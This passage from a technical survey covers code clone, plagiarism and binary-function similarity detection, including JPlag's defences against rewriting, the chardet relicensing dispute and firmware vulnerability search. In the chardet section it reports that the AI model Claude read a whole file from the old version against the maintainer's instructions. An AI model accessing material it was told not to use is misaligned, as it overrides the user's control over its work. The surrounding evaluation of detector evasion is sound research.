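How many of BigCloneBench's labels are wrong depends on what counts as a clone, which researchers dispute. If code that performs the same task counts, many of the labels are correct. *BigCloneBench: A Retrospective and Roadmap* (IEEE, 2022), by two of the dataset's creators, appeared in the same workshop volume as the 2022 criticism. It is unclear whether they have responded to the estimates of wrong labels. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul accept that BigCloneBench has been useful for its original purpose, measuring the recall of clone detection tools.

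F1 can also be misleading on this dataset. On the rewritten code, ASTNN still had an F1 of 88.6%, but it classified 98.6% of the non-clones as clones. About 80% of the pairs in that test were labeled as clones, so a detector that classified every pair as a clone would have had about the same F1.

ASTNN scored 95.9% on the original code when it processed programs in batches, but 88.8% when Xu and colleagues gave it one pair at a time. The other programs in a batch can affect its result for a pair.

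The losses on GCJ and OJClone don't depend on these labels, so they are the better evidence that rewriting harms learned detectors.

### JPlag and its defences

JPlag, a tool that universities use to find copied programming assignments, does not use machine learning. It turns each program into a sequence of tokens for elements such as loops, assignments and calls, and drops names, data types and values. Renaming therefore does not affect its results, though it does affect CodeBERT's.

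JPlag then looks for runs of tokens that appear in both programs and calculates

average similarity = 2 × matched tokens / total tokens in both programs

JPlag ignores runs of matching tokens below a minimum length, because almost any two programs share some short runs. *Same Same But Different* (2025) points out that this minimum prevents false positives but also creates a weakness. If the minimum is 9 tokens and two programs share a run of 12, JPlag counts all 12. If an edit splits that run into two runs of 6, JPlag counts none of them, although nearly all of the shared code is still there.

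Sağlam and Schmid (2025), in *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI*, measured this weakness on six sets of student programs. They also tested two defences that Sağlam had helped to develop:

- **Normalisation** works out which statements depend on one another. It removes those that have no effect and puts the rest in a standard order before JPlag compares the programs.
- **Match merging** joins neighbouring matches across small gaps after the comparison, whatever caused the gaps.

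The table gives median similarities for one assignment, a noughts-and-crosses game in Java. The 626 student programs had an average of 236 lines.

| Pair | No defence | Normalisation | Match merging | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated student programs | 6.1% | 6.2% | 7.8% | 7.9% |
| Copy with automatically added statements | 5.3% | 99.5% | 22.4% | 99.5% |
| Copy with automatically restructured code | 13.9% | 13.1% | 25.5% | 25.3% |
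| Copy rewritten by GPT-4 | 28.2% | 28.0% | 39.0% | 38.1% |

Without a defence, the typical copy with added statements looked less like its source than an unrelated program did. Normalisation almost completely solved this problem in Java because it removes the statements the tool adds. It was less effective on two sets of C++ programs, with medians of about 40% for normalisation alone and 74% when combined with match merging.

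Normalisation did not help with restructured code, which contains few useless statements to remove. Match merging nearly doubled the similarity, to a median of 25%, but there was still some overlap with the scores of unrelated programs.

The results for GPT-4 varied more between assignments than the others did. On one C++ assignment, the two defences together reduced the gap between copies and unrelated programs from 9.9 to 7.5 percentage points. Sağlam and Schmid's conclusion that the defences improve resistance to AI rewriting does not hold for this assignment. GPT-4 is also an old model. It failed to produce a valid rewrite of three programs with more than 300 lines, even after more than 50 attempts. Current models can handle much larger programs, so the study probably understates the problem.

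The defences also make evasion slower. The researchers used a tool that keeps editing a copy until JPlag's score falls to 25%. With both defences on, the median time to reach that score rose from 24 to 110 minutes for one assignment and from 48 to 190 for another. The typical edited program was more than four times as long as the original, which a teacher would probably notice.

GPT-4 also wrote programs from the assignment text alone. For the noughts-and-crosses game, pairs of these programs had a median similarity of 28% with both defences on, compared with 8% for pairs of student programs. The researchers calculated that a teacher who checked the 158 highest-scoring pairs out of 220,780 would see 90% of the generated programs at least once. The generated programs were similar because the same model wrote them, so similarity well above the usual level can arise without copying.

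### Short assignments

People working independently often write nearly the same code for a very short assignment, but there seems to be little published evidence on how often this misleads a plagiarism detector. The shortest programs in the study by Sağlam and Schmid averaged 85 lines, and the median similarity of unrelated pairs was 0%. Evidently 85 lines give students enough freedom to write different programs, but a single function may not.

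Suppose the assignment is to write `clamp_length`. A detector might turn it into seven tokens: the start of the function, the start of the `if`, a call, a return, the end of the `if`, another return and the end of the function. The detector would miss even an exact copy if the minimum match length were 9, but lowering it to 5 would produce a perfect match between all students who wrote the obvious solution.

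The copies and the independent solutions have identical tokens, so no minimum can separate them. The teacher would need evidence that the detector discards, such as the same spelling mistake in a comment.

Match merging could produce more chance matches because it joins matches that would be too weak alone. With both defences on, the median similarity of unrelated programs rose by 0.9 to 6.8 percentage points, depending on the assignment. Sağlam and Schmid consider this increase negligible, but teachers investigate the highest-scoring pairs, so a small rise in the median is weak evidence that false accusations would not increase. The researchers also stress that a person must inspect each suspicious pair before deciding whether it is plagiarism.

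### The chardet dispute

People also use similarity scores outside the classroom, as in a disagreement over the Python library chardet. Chardet detects the character encoding of text and has more than 130 million downloads a month. Mark Pilgrim released version 1.0 in 2006 under the LGPL, which requires modified versions to keep the same terms. Corbet (2026) reports in *The relicensing of chardet* that the maintainer Dan Blanchard released version 7.0.0 under the much looser MIT licence.

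Blanchard rewrote the library in five days with Anthropic's model Claude. According to Ronacher, a programmer who also wanted a looser licence, Pilgrim considers the result a derived work, while Blanchard considers it a new one.

In *chardet rewrite controversy*, Blanchard compared the versions with JPlag. He reports both the average similarity and the maximum similarity, which is the number of matched tokens divided by the length of the shorter program.

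| Versions | Average similarity | Maximum similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.0 and 5.2.0 | 99.08% | 99.11% |
| 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 | 3.30% | 80.05% |
| 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.04% | 1.30% |
| 1.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.50% | 0.65% |

JPlag found only 47 matching tokens between versions 6.0.0 and 7.0.0, in three places. One match is import lines, and another is code that sets up a command-line program. The third pairs a list of language codes with a series of unrelated assignments.

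The 3.3% average in the second row is misleading. Version 6.0.0 kept the detection code from 5.2.0, and Blanchard agrees that it is a derivative, but 6.0.0 also added a huge amount of other code, which lowered the average. Such additions don't affect the maximum, so it is more useful when two programs differ greatly in size.

A second tool, Copydetect, compared individual files. Its highest score between 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 was 59%, for a three-line file of a kind that many Python packages contain. A 10% match between two larger files is more interesting because both count zero bytes to recognise certain encodings and contain a table of equivalent encodings. Blanchard argues that any author would arrive at these independently, which is plausible but harder to verify than a match between import lines.

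All these measurements come from Blanchard, who has an interest in the outcome, and no independent check seems to have appeared. The maximum similarities Willison reports, 1.29% with the previous release and 0.64% with version 1.1, also come from Blanchard. The code is public, so anyone could repeat the comparison.

If the scores are right, they are strong evidence that 7.0.0 contains no large blocks of old code, even renamed ones. They do not rule out a heavily edited copy, because the noughts-and-crosses copies scored only 5.3% without defences. But differences in size and design make heavy editing seem unlikely. Version 7.0.0 has about 4,000 lines, while 6.0.0 had about 10,600, excluding its generated data. Version 6.0.0 ran many detectors in parallel and compared their confidence, while 7.0.0 passes the text through a series of filters.

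A low score also doesn't show that the author never saw the original, because it measures only what the two programs have in common. Chardet's source code was in Claude's training data. Blanchard's logs show that Claude also read all of a 567-line file from version 6.0.0, against his instructions, although the new detection engine was already complete by then.

A low similarity score does not settle the legal question either, since courts may also consider a program's structure and organisation. Richard Fontana, a co-author of version 3 of the LGPL, saw no basis for requiring chardet 7.0.0 to use that licence. In a comment quoted by Willison (2026), he said that, as far as he knew, nobody had identified copyrightable material surviving from the earlier versions. His opinion was informal, and Blanchard says that no court has yet ruled on an AI-assisted rewrite.

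## What makes matching more robust

No model can tell the setters `set_level` and `set_count` apart by their own code, but different functions call them. Much of the improvement over Asteria comes from using evidence outside a function's body, such as its callers. Other remedies change how a model represents a function, what it trains on, or what happens to its list of candidates afterwards.

### Calling context in Asteria-Pro

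Asteria-Pro keeps Asteria's tree network but adds a filter before it and a re-ranking step after it. Both steps rely mainly on callees, including the names that survive stripping.

The filter chooses one of three tests, depending on what the query contains:

1. If the query has named callees, the filter compares the two lists of names. The score is twice the length of the longest common sequence, divided by the total length of both lists. The filter removes candidates that score below 0.1.
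2. If the query has callees but no names, the filter compares the numbers of callees and requires a ratio of at least 0.8.
3. If the query is a leaf function, the filter takes each function that calls it, finds similar functions in the target program and keeps everything they call. If the query contains strings, the filter then removes candidates whose strings differ too much.

Suppose the query calls `malloc`, `memcpy` and `free`, and the compiler has replaced `memcpy` with plain instructions in the true match. The score, counting whole names, is 2 × 2 / (3 + 2) = 0.8, which is well above the threshold of 0.1, so the true match is kept. In tests by Yang and colleagues, that threshold removed an average of 9,667 of 10,000 candidates and kept 98.1% of the true matches. A threshold of 0.5 removed only 139 more candidates and kept 97.4% of the true matches.

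The third test can help match `set_level`. Suppose `open_session` calls `set_level` and two library functions. If a function in the firmware calls the same two library functions, it is probably `open_session`, and the match for `set_level` is among its callees. This fails if the compiler inlines `set_level`, or if someone has copied `set_level` into another program, where different functions call it. Yang and colleagues assume that homologous functions come from the same software and have equivalent callers. This assumption suits a search for old OpenSSL bugs in copies of OpenSSL better than a search for copied code in unrelated programs.

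The re-ranking step takes the 20 best candidates and computes

match score = number of shared callee names + sum of the similarities of unnamed callees

final score = 0.1 × AST similarity + 0.9 × match score

For each unnamed callee of a candidate, the step uses Asteria's network to find the most similar unnamed callee of the query, then adds that similarity to the sum. As printed, the formula has no penalty for extra callees. Suppose the query and its true match each have four unnamed callees, and each of the match's callees has a best similarity of 0.95. The true match scores 3.8. An unrelated candidate with five unnamed callees at 0.80 each would score 4.0 and rank higher, regardless of the AST similarities.

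The formula still works well on average. The table gives results across processors, with 10,000 unrelated functions in each search.

| Version | MRR | Recall@1 | Recall@10 | Time per search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteria | 0.734 | 0.657 | 0.877 | 1,890 s |
| Asteria with the filter | 0.824 | 0.764 | 0.929 | 58 s |
| Asteria with re-ranking | 0.882 | 0.864 | 0.910 | 1,890 s |
| Asteria-Pro (both) | 0.908 | 0.896 | 0.940 | 59 s |

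Yang and colleagues also varied the weights in the final score. The MRR was 0.824 with all the weight on the AST similarity and 0.901 with none, which is only 0.007 below the best result. So once the list is down to 20 plausible candidates, the callees contain nearly all the information for ranking them.

The neural network is still needed even at zero weight, because it picks the 20 candidates, compares the unnamed callees, and orders the candidates when the query is a leaf function. The closest thing to a test without the network is Diaphora, which uses no learning. Its MRR rose from 0.020 to 0.772 with both modules, which is higher than Asteria's 0.734 without them, although the re-ranking step may still have used Asteria's network for unnamed callees.

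Context also helps when the compiler changes. It raised the MRR between GCC and icc from 0.319 to 0.560, but Asteria-Pro still ranked a wrong function first in just over half of searches. Yang and colleagues did not test obfuscated code or different optimisation levels, and they expect a substantial loss with the latter. Obfuscator-LLVM should leave most of the callee evidence intact, but a tool that hides or redirects calls would be a bigger problem.

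The study gives no separate results for small functions or leaf functions, so it doesn't show how much looking at callers helps where that help is most needed. It also didn't test an adversary who knew that the ranking depends on callees.

### Asteria-Pro's firmware search

Yang and colleagues then searched 3,483,136 functions from 779 firmware images for 90 known vulnerable functions. They compared each vulnerable function only with copies of the same software, which made the search much easier than the 2021 one. Asteria-Pro returned 5,604 candidates, and a similarity threshold of 0.89 reduced these to 1,617. The researchers confirmed 1,482 of them as vulnerable, a precision of 91.65%.

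The researchers confirmed 1,456 of the 1,482 functions by matching the function name and checking that the software version was in the vulnerable range. An analyst could have found these functions by name, without a similarity model. In 47 harder cases, the name was gone, and the researchers confirmed 26 of them (55%) by comparing the code. Most of the other 21 came from binaries that did not contain the vulnerable function.

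To estimate recall, Yang and colleagues checked a random 1,000 of the 5,604 candidates by hand. They found 205 vulnerable functions, of which Asteria-Pro had reported 53, or 25.85%. The figure is probably low because the threshold was the average score of homologous functions in the earlier tests, so a large share of true matches should fall below it. The estimate also leaves out any vulnerable functions that never reached the candidate list, and counting them would lower recall further.

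However, the precision and recall figures are inconsistent. If 1,482 of the 5,604 candidates were confirmed reports, a random sample of 1,000 should contain about 264 of them, but the manual check found 53. That gap is too large to be due to chance. The manual check may have used a stricter definition of "vulnerable", or the sample may not have been random, so the recall figure is only rough. It is still a useful warning that we can learn little about what a search missed from its high precision after a strict threshold.

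The search did find some inlined code. In the network tool tcpdump, the compiler had copied the vulnerable function `nfs_printfh` into `parsefh`, and Asteria-Pro ranked `parsefh` first. Yang and colleagues found eight more such cases. Calls inside the copied code remain after inlining, so they can still match.

### Rarity weighting in BSim

An analyst also needs to know how much evidence supports a match. BSim, a search feature in Ghidra, the US National Security Agency's free analysis tool, gives each match one score for how similar the functions are and another for how significant that similarity is.

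According to Ghidra's *Introduction to BSim*, the decompiler produces a list of features for each function, each describing a small piece of data flow or control flow. BSim deliberately leaves out constant values, register names, and data types. This makes builds for different processors easier to match, but it should also give `clamp_length` and `clamp_name` the same features.

The similarity score is a cosine between 0 and 1 that weights some features more than others. According to Ghidra's *Package generic.lsh.vector*, a feature's weight combines its rarity in code generally with the number of times it occurs in the function. Suppose a function has four common features with a weight of 1 and one rare feature with a weight of 3. A candidate that shares the four common features but has a different rare one scores 4/13, or 0.31. A candidate that shares the rare feature and three of the common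 ones also matches four features out of five, but it scores 12/13, or 0.92.

The second score, which Ghidra calls confidence, is a log-likelihood ratio, like the score in Esh. It has no upper limit, so a match between long functions can score much higher than one between short functions. ghidriff is a tool that uses BSim to compare program versions. Its documentation, *Binary Similarity BSIM*, gives typical values of 10 for small identical functions and 100 for larger ones. `set_level` and `set_count` would therefore have a perfect similarity of 1 but a low confidence, so the analyst could see that the match is weak evidence.

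Confidence can still be misleading when BSim adds it up over a whole program. Thirty identical setters at 10 each would contribute 300, as much as three large functions. According to Ghidra's help page, very small functions and common library functions can produce false positives and inflate the total. The recommended fix is to count each function's matches in the database, then leave out the functions with too many. This is sensible for identifying a library, but it could exclude a short vulnerable function.

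Two functions with a similarity of 1 are not necessarily interchangeable. Ghidra's *Evaluating Matches and Applying Information* tells users to make sure the data types are the same before copying them from a match. These pages are user instructions, and none measures how much the weighting improves accuracy, how BSim performs on small functions, or whether it withstands an adversary.

### Dominance relations in ORCAS

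Obfuscation can change a function's control-flow graph (CFG) so much that the original edges disappear. The model ORCAS replaces these edges with dominance and post-dominance relations between blocks, which should survive more often. One block dominates another if every path from the function's entry to the second block goes through the first. It post-dominates the second block if every path from that block to the function's exit goes through the first.

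In the unoptimised build of `clamp_length`, the first block dominates the other three, and the shared exit post-dominates all the blocks before it. If an obfuscator inserts a block between the comparison and the call to `log_error`, the direct edge between them disappears. Every path to the call still goes through the comparison, so the first block still dominates the block containing the call.

Flattening is harder to withstand because it dispatches blocks from a central `switch`. When two blocks are dispatched this way, the graph has a direct path from the `switch` to each, so neither dominates the other, even if the program always runs them in the same order.

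*ORCAS* measured this stability on about 1,800 functions obfuscated with both bogus control flow and flattening, by counting the edits needed to turn the original graph into the obfuscated one. For functions with more than 150 blocks, the CFG needed 1,084 edits on average and the tree of dominance relations needed 828, or 23.6% fewer. Part of this advantage may come from the tree having fewer edges to edit, and 828 edits is still a lot of change.

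The full ORCAS model starts from Ghidra's processor-independent version of the code. It builds a graph like HermesSim's, but removes the control-flow edges, adds a node for each basic block, and connects the blocks by dominance and post-dominance. It also adds edges linking each instruction to its block. The graph keeps constants and the names of standard library functions, so the model has a way to distinguish `clamp_length` from `clamp_name`. A graph neural network then produces the embedding.

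The next table shows how well six models matched ordinary functions to obfuscated versions in four open-source programs, with 100 unrelated pairs for every homologous pair. The score combines precision and recall over all thresholds, and random guessing would score about 0.01. CRABS-former is a version of jTrans with extra rules for simplifying x64 and ARM instructions.

| Model | Bogus control flow | Flattening | Substitution | All three |
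|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 0.081 | 0.080 | 0.147 | 0.053 |
| jTrans | 0.089 | 0.082 | 0.481 | 0.021 |
| CRABS-former | 0.063 | 0.017 | 0.708 | 0.012 |
| GMN | 0.317 | 0.189 | 0.533 | 0.144 |
| HermesSim | 0.878 | 0.892 | 0.943 | 0.764 |
| ORCAS | 0.921 | 0.939 | 0.966 | 0.865 |

ORCAS beat HermesSim by 0.043 on bogus control flow, 0.047 on flattening and 0.023 on substitution. With all three, the gain was 0.101. (The paper's text says 12.1%, which does not match its own table.)

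Dominance explains less than half of ORCAS's largest gain over HermesSim. Removing both dominance relations from the graph lowered the score on the triple combination by only about 4%. The rest of the gain must come from other differences between the two models, such as the links between instructions and blocks. The reduced version also had no control-flow edges, so the test shows that dominance is better than no relation between blocks, but it doesn't show whether dominance is better than control flow.

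In a search among 2,000 functions where processor, optimisation level and obfuscation could all differ, Recall@1 was 0.653 for ORCAS and 0.557 for HermesSim. In another test, the models searched for eight known vulnerable functions in pools of 18,719 to 57,673 functions. For one of the eight, from the image library OpenJPEG, ORCAS placed all ten versions in the top ten, a recall 43% higher than HermesSim's. But the researchers turned off most inlining to make the vulnerable functions easier to locate, which removed one of the main causes of missed matches.

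All the obfuscated code came from Obfuscator-LLVM. *ORCAS* reports no results by function size, and a function with two or three blocks has few dominance relations to compare. The study also does not test changes chosen to disturb these relations.

### Training on transformed code

If a model's training data includes original and obfuscated builds of the same function as homologous pairs, the model can learn to ignore the obfuscator's changes without any change to its design. In EXHIB, the five models trained on such pairs lost little or no AUC on obfuscated code. Retraining also restored most of the accuracy of the source-code detectors that Zhang and colleagues tested.

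Training on obfuscated code is not always enough, as the table above shows. *ORCAS* retrained jTrans and CRABS-former on data that included code from Obfuscator-LLVM. Both did fairly well on substitution, but on the triple combination they were hardly better than guessing. One likely reason is that obfuscation makes functions longer, so a model that reads only about 512 tokens may not receive the whole function, however well it is trained.

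These two results may be unusually low, though. In the same study, jTrans had a Recall@1 of 1.9% across optimisation levels in a pool of 1,000, while the CLAP paper reports an average of 53.9% for it in a pool of 10,000. The obfuscated functions in the ORCAS pool explain some of the gap, but probably not all.

SAFE's AUC of 0.92 on obfuscated code in EXHIB is closer than it looks to its score of 0.053 to 0.147 here. At that AUC, about eight out of 100 unrelated pairs score above a typical homologous pair, so only about one in nine of the pairs scoring at least that high is a true match.

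The amount of computation needed for training is an obstacle for Asteria. Yang and colleagues had to process one pair at a time, so 60 passes over about 504,000 pairs took some 30 million steps. They doubt that training across optimisation levels would be practical. Adding one obfuscated pair for each existing pair would double the work.

Training on known changes also doesn't guarantee that a model will handle new ones, and neither EXHIB nor the study by Zhang and colleagues tested this. JPlag's defences, which involve no training, were given a tougher test, using a tool that kept editing each copy until its similarity score fell even with the defences on. The defences slowed the tool but did not stop it.

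Nobody seems to have measured how such training affects small functions. A model that learns to ignore an extra branch may also ignore the only branch that distinguishes two short functions. A fair test would compare false matches among unmodified short functions before and after the retraining.

### Comparing executions

Obfuscation has to preserve what a function does, so a method can run two functions on the same inputs and compare the results. `clamp_length` and `clamp_name` both return 100 for an input of 100, but for an input of 1,000, the first returns 512 and the second returns 1,000. Flattening either function would not change these values.

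BinMatch, a 2018 system for 32-bit x86 programs, runs the query function on the program's own test cases and records its inputs, memory contents and behaviour. It then emulates each candidate function with the same inputs and memory contents, and compares the two functions' behaviour. Functions are less likely to reject these realistic inputs immediately than random ones. In its developers' tests on more than 100 million function pairs from eight projects, including obfuscated builds, BinMatch was more accurate than the leading tools of the time. These results predate most of the neural models discussed here, so they don't show how BinMatch would compare with HermesSim or ORCAS.

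The method needs test cases that reach the query function, and it must emulate every candidate. Yang and colleagues consider running code unsuitable for large firmware searches because firmware depends on particular devices and is difficult to emulate. Test cases can also miss the relevant behaviour. If no test case gives `clamp_length` an input above 512, the method can't distinguish it from `clamp_name`. An older method, blanket execution, avoids missing coverage by overriding the program's normal logic so that every instruction runs, but this produces some states that the program could never reach in a normal run.

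Small functions remain difficult to tell apart, since running `set_level` and `set_count` would only confirm that they behave the same way. An adversary who knows about the method might add behaviour that depends on the environment, so good results on standard obfuscators don't show how well the method would work against such an adversary.

### Language models as a second check

A language model can compare the query with each of the best candidates and reject false matches. Given the decompiled code, it can use details that many embeddings lose. For example, it could reject `clamp_name` as a match for `clamp_length` because their limits and log messages differ.

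Checking the top candidates again helps only when the true match is among them. Asteria ranks the true match first in 65.7% of searches and in the top ten in 87.7%, so even a perfect check of the top ten could not raise Recall@1 above 87.7%. For Asteria-Pro, such a check could add at most 4.4 percentage points. Firmware searches could gain more. In the study by Shi and colleagues, taking fifty candidates instead of ten nearly doubled recall but let in many more false matches. A reliable checker could remove many of these, but it would have to make fifty comparisons per query.

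Few studies have directly measured how much this kind of check, which Co²FuLL uses, helps when both functions are binary. The closest evidence comes from source code. In the 2026 study by Xu and colleagues, general language models lost less accuracy on the rewritten GCJ programs than any trained detector did. But the models had to decide whether two programs did a similar task, which is an easier standard to meet than whether they came from the same source.

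In *Beyond Embeddings*, Gagnon, Ding and colleagues (2025) use a language model before the comparison to extract readable features from machine code. An analyst can inspect these features, unlike the numbers in an embedding. The language model describes functions rather than checking candidate matches.

*A Deep Dive to Explore the Reason for the Performance Decline* gives one example where readable text helps matching and one where it fails. In the first, a function had changed greatly between optimisation levels, and HermesSim gave the true match a similarity of only 0.25. DeJina, a model that uses names and strings from decompiled code, gave it 0.89 and ranked it first. In the second, the function was simple, and DeJina missed the match that HermesSim found. The decompiled query contained names such as `needle`, `src` and `dest`, so names in one build can mislead the model when the code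 is short.

A language model that checks short functions would probably have the same difficulty. Given only the two setters, it would have no basis for choosing between them, and a confident explanation would make a wrong choice harder to notice. Whoever wrote the program also controls its names and strings, so a useful test would include short functions with misleading names and let an adversary revise the code after seeing the model's output.
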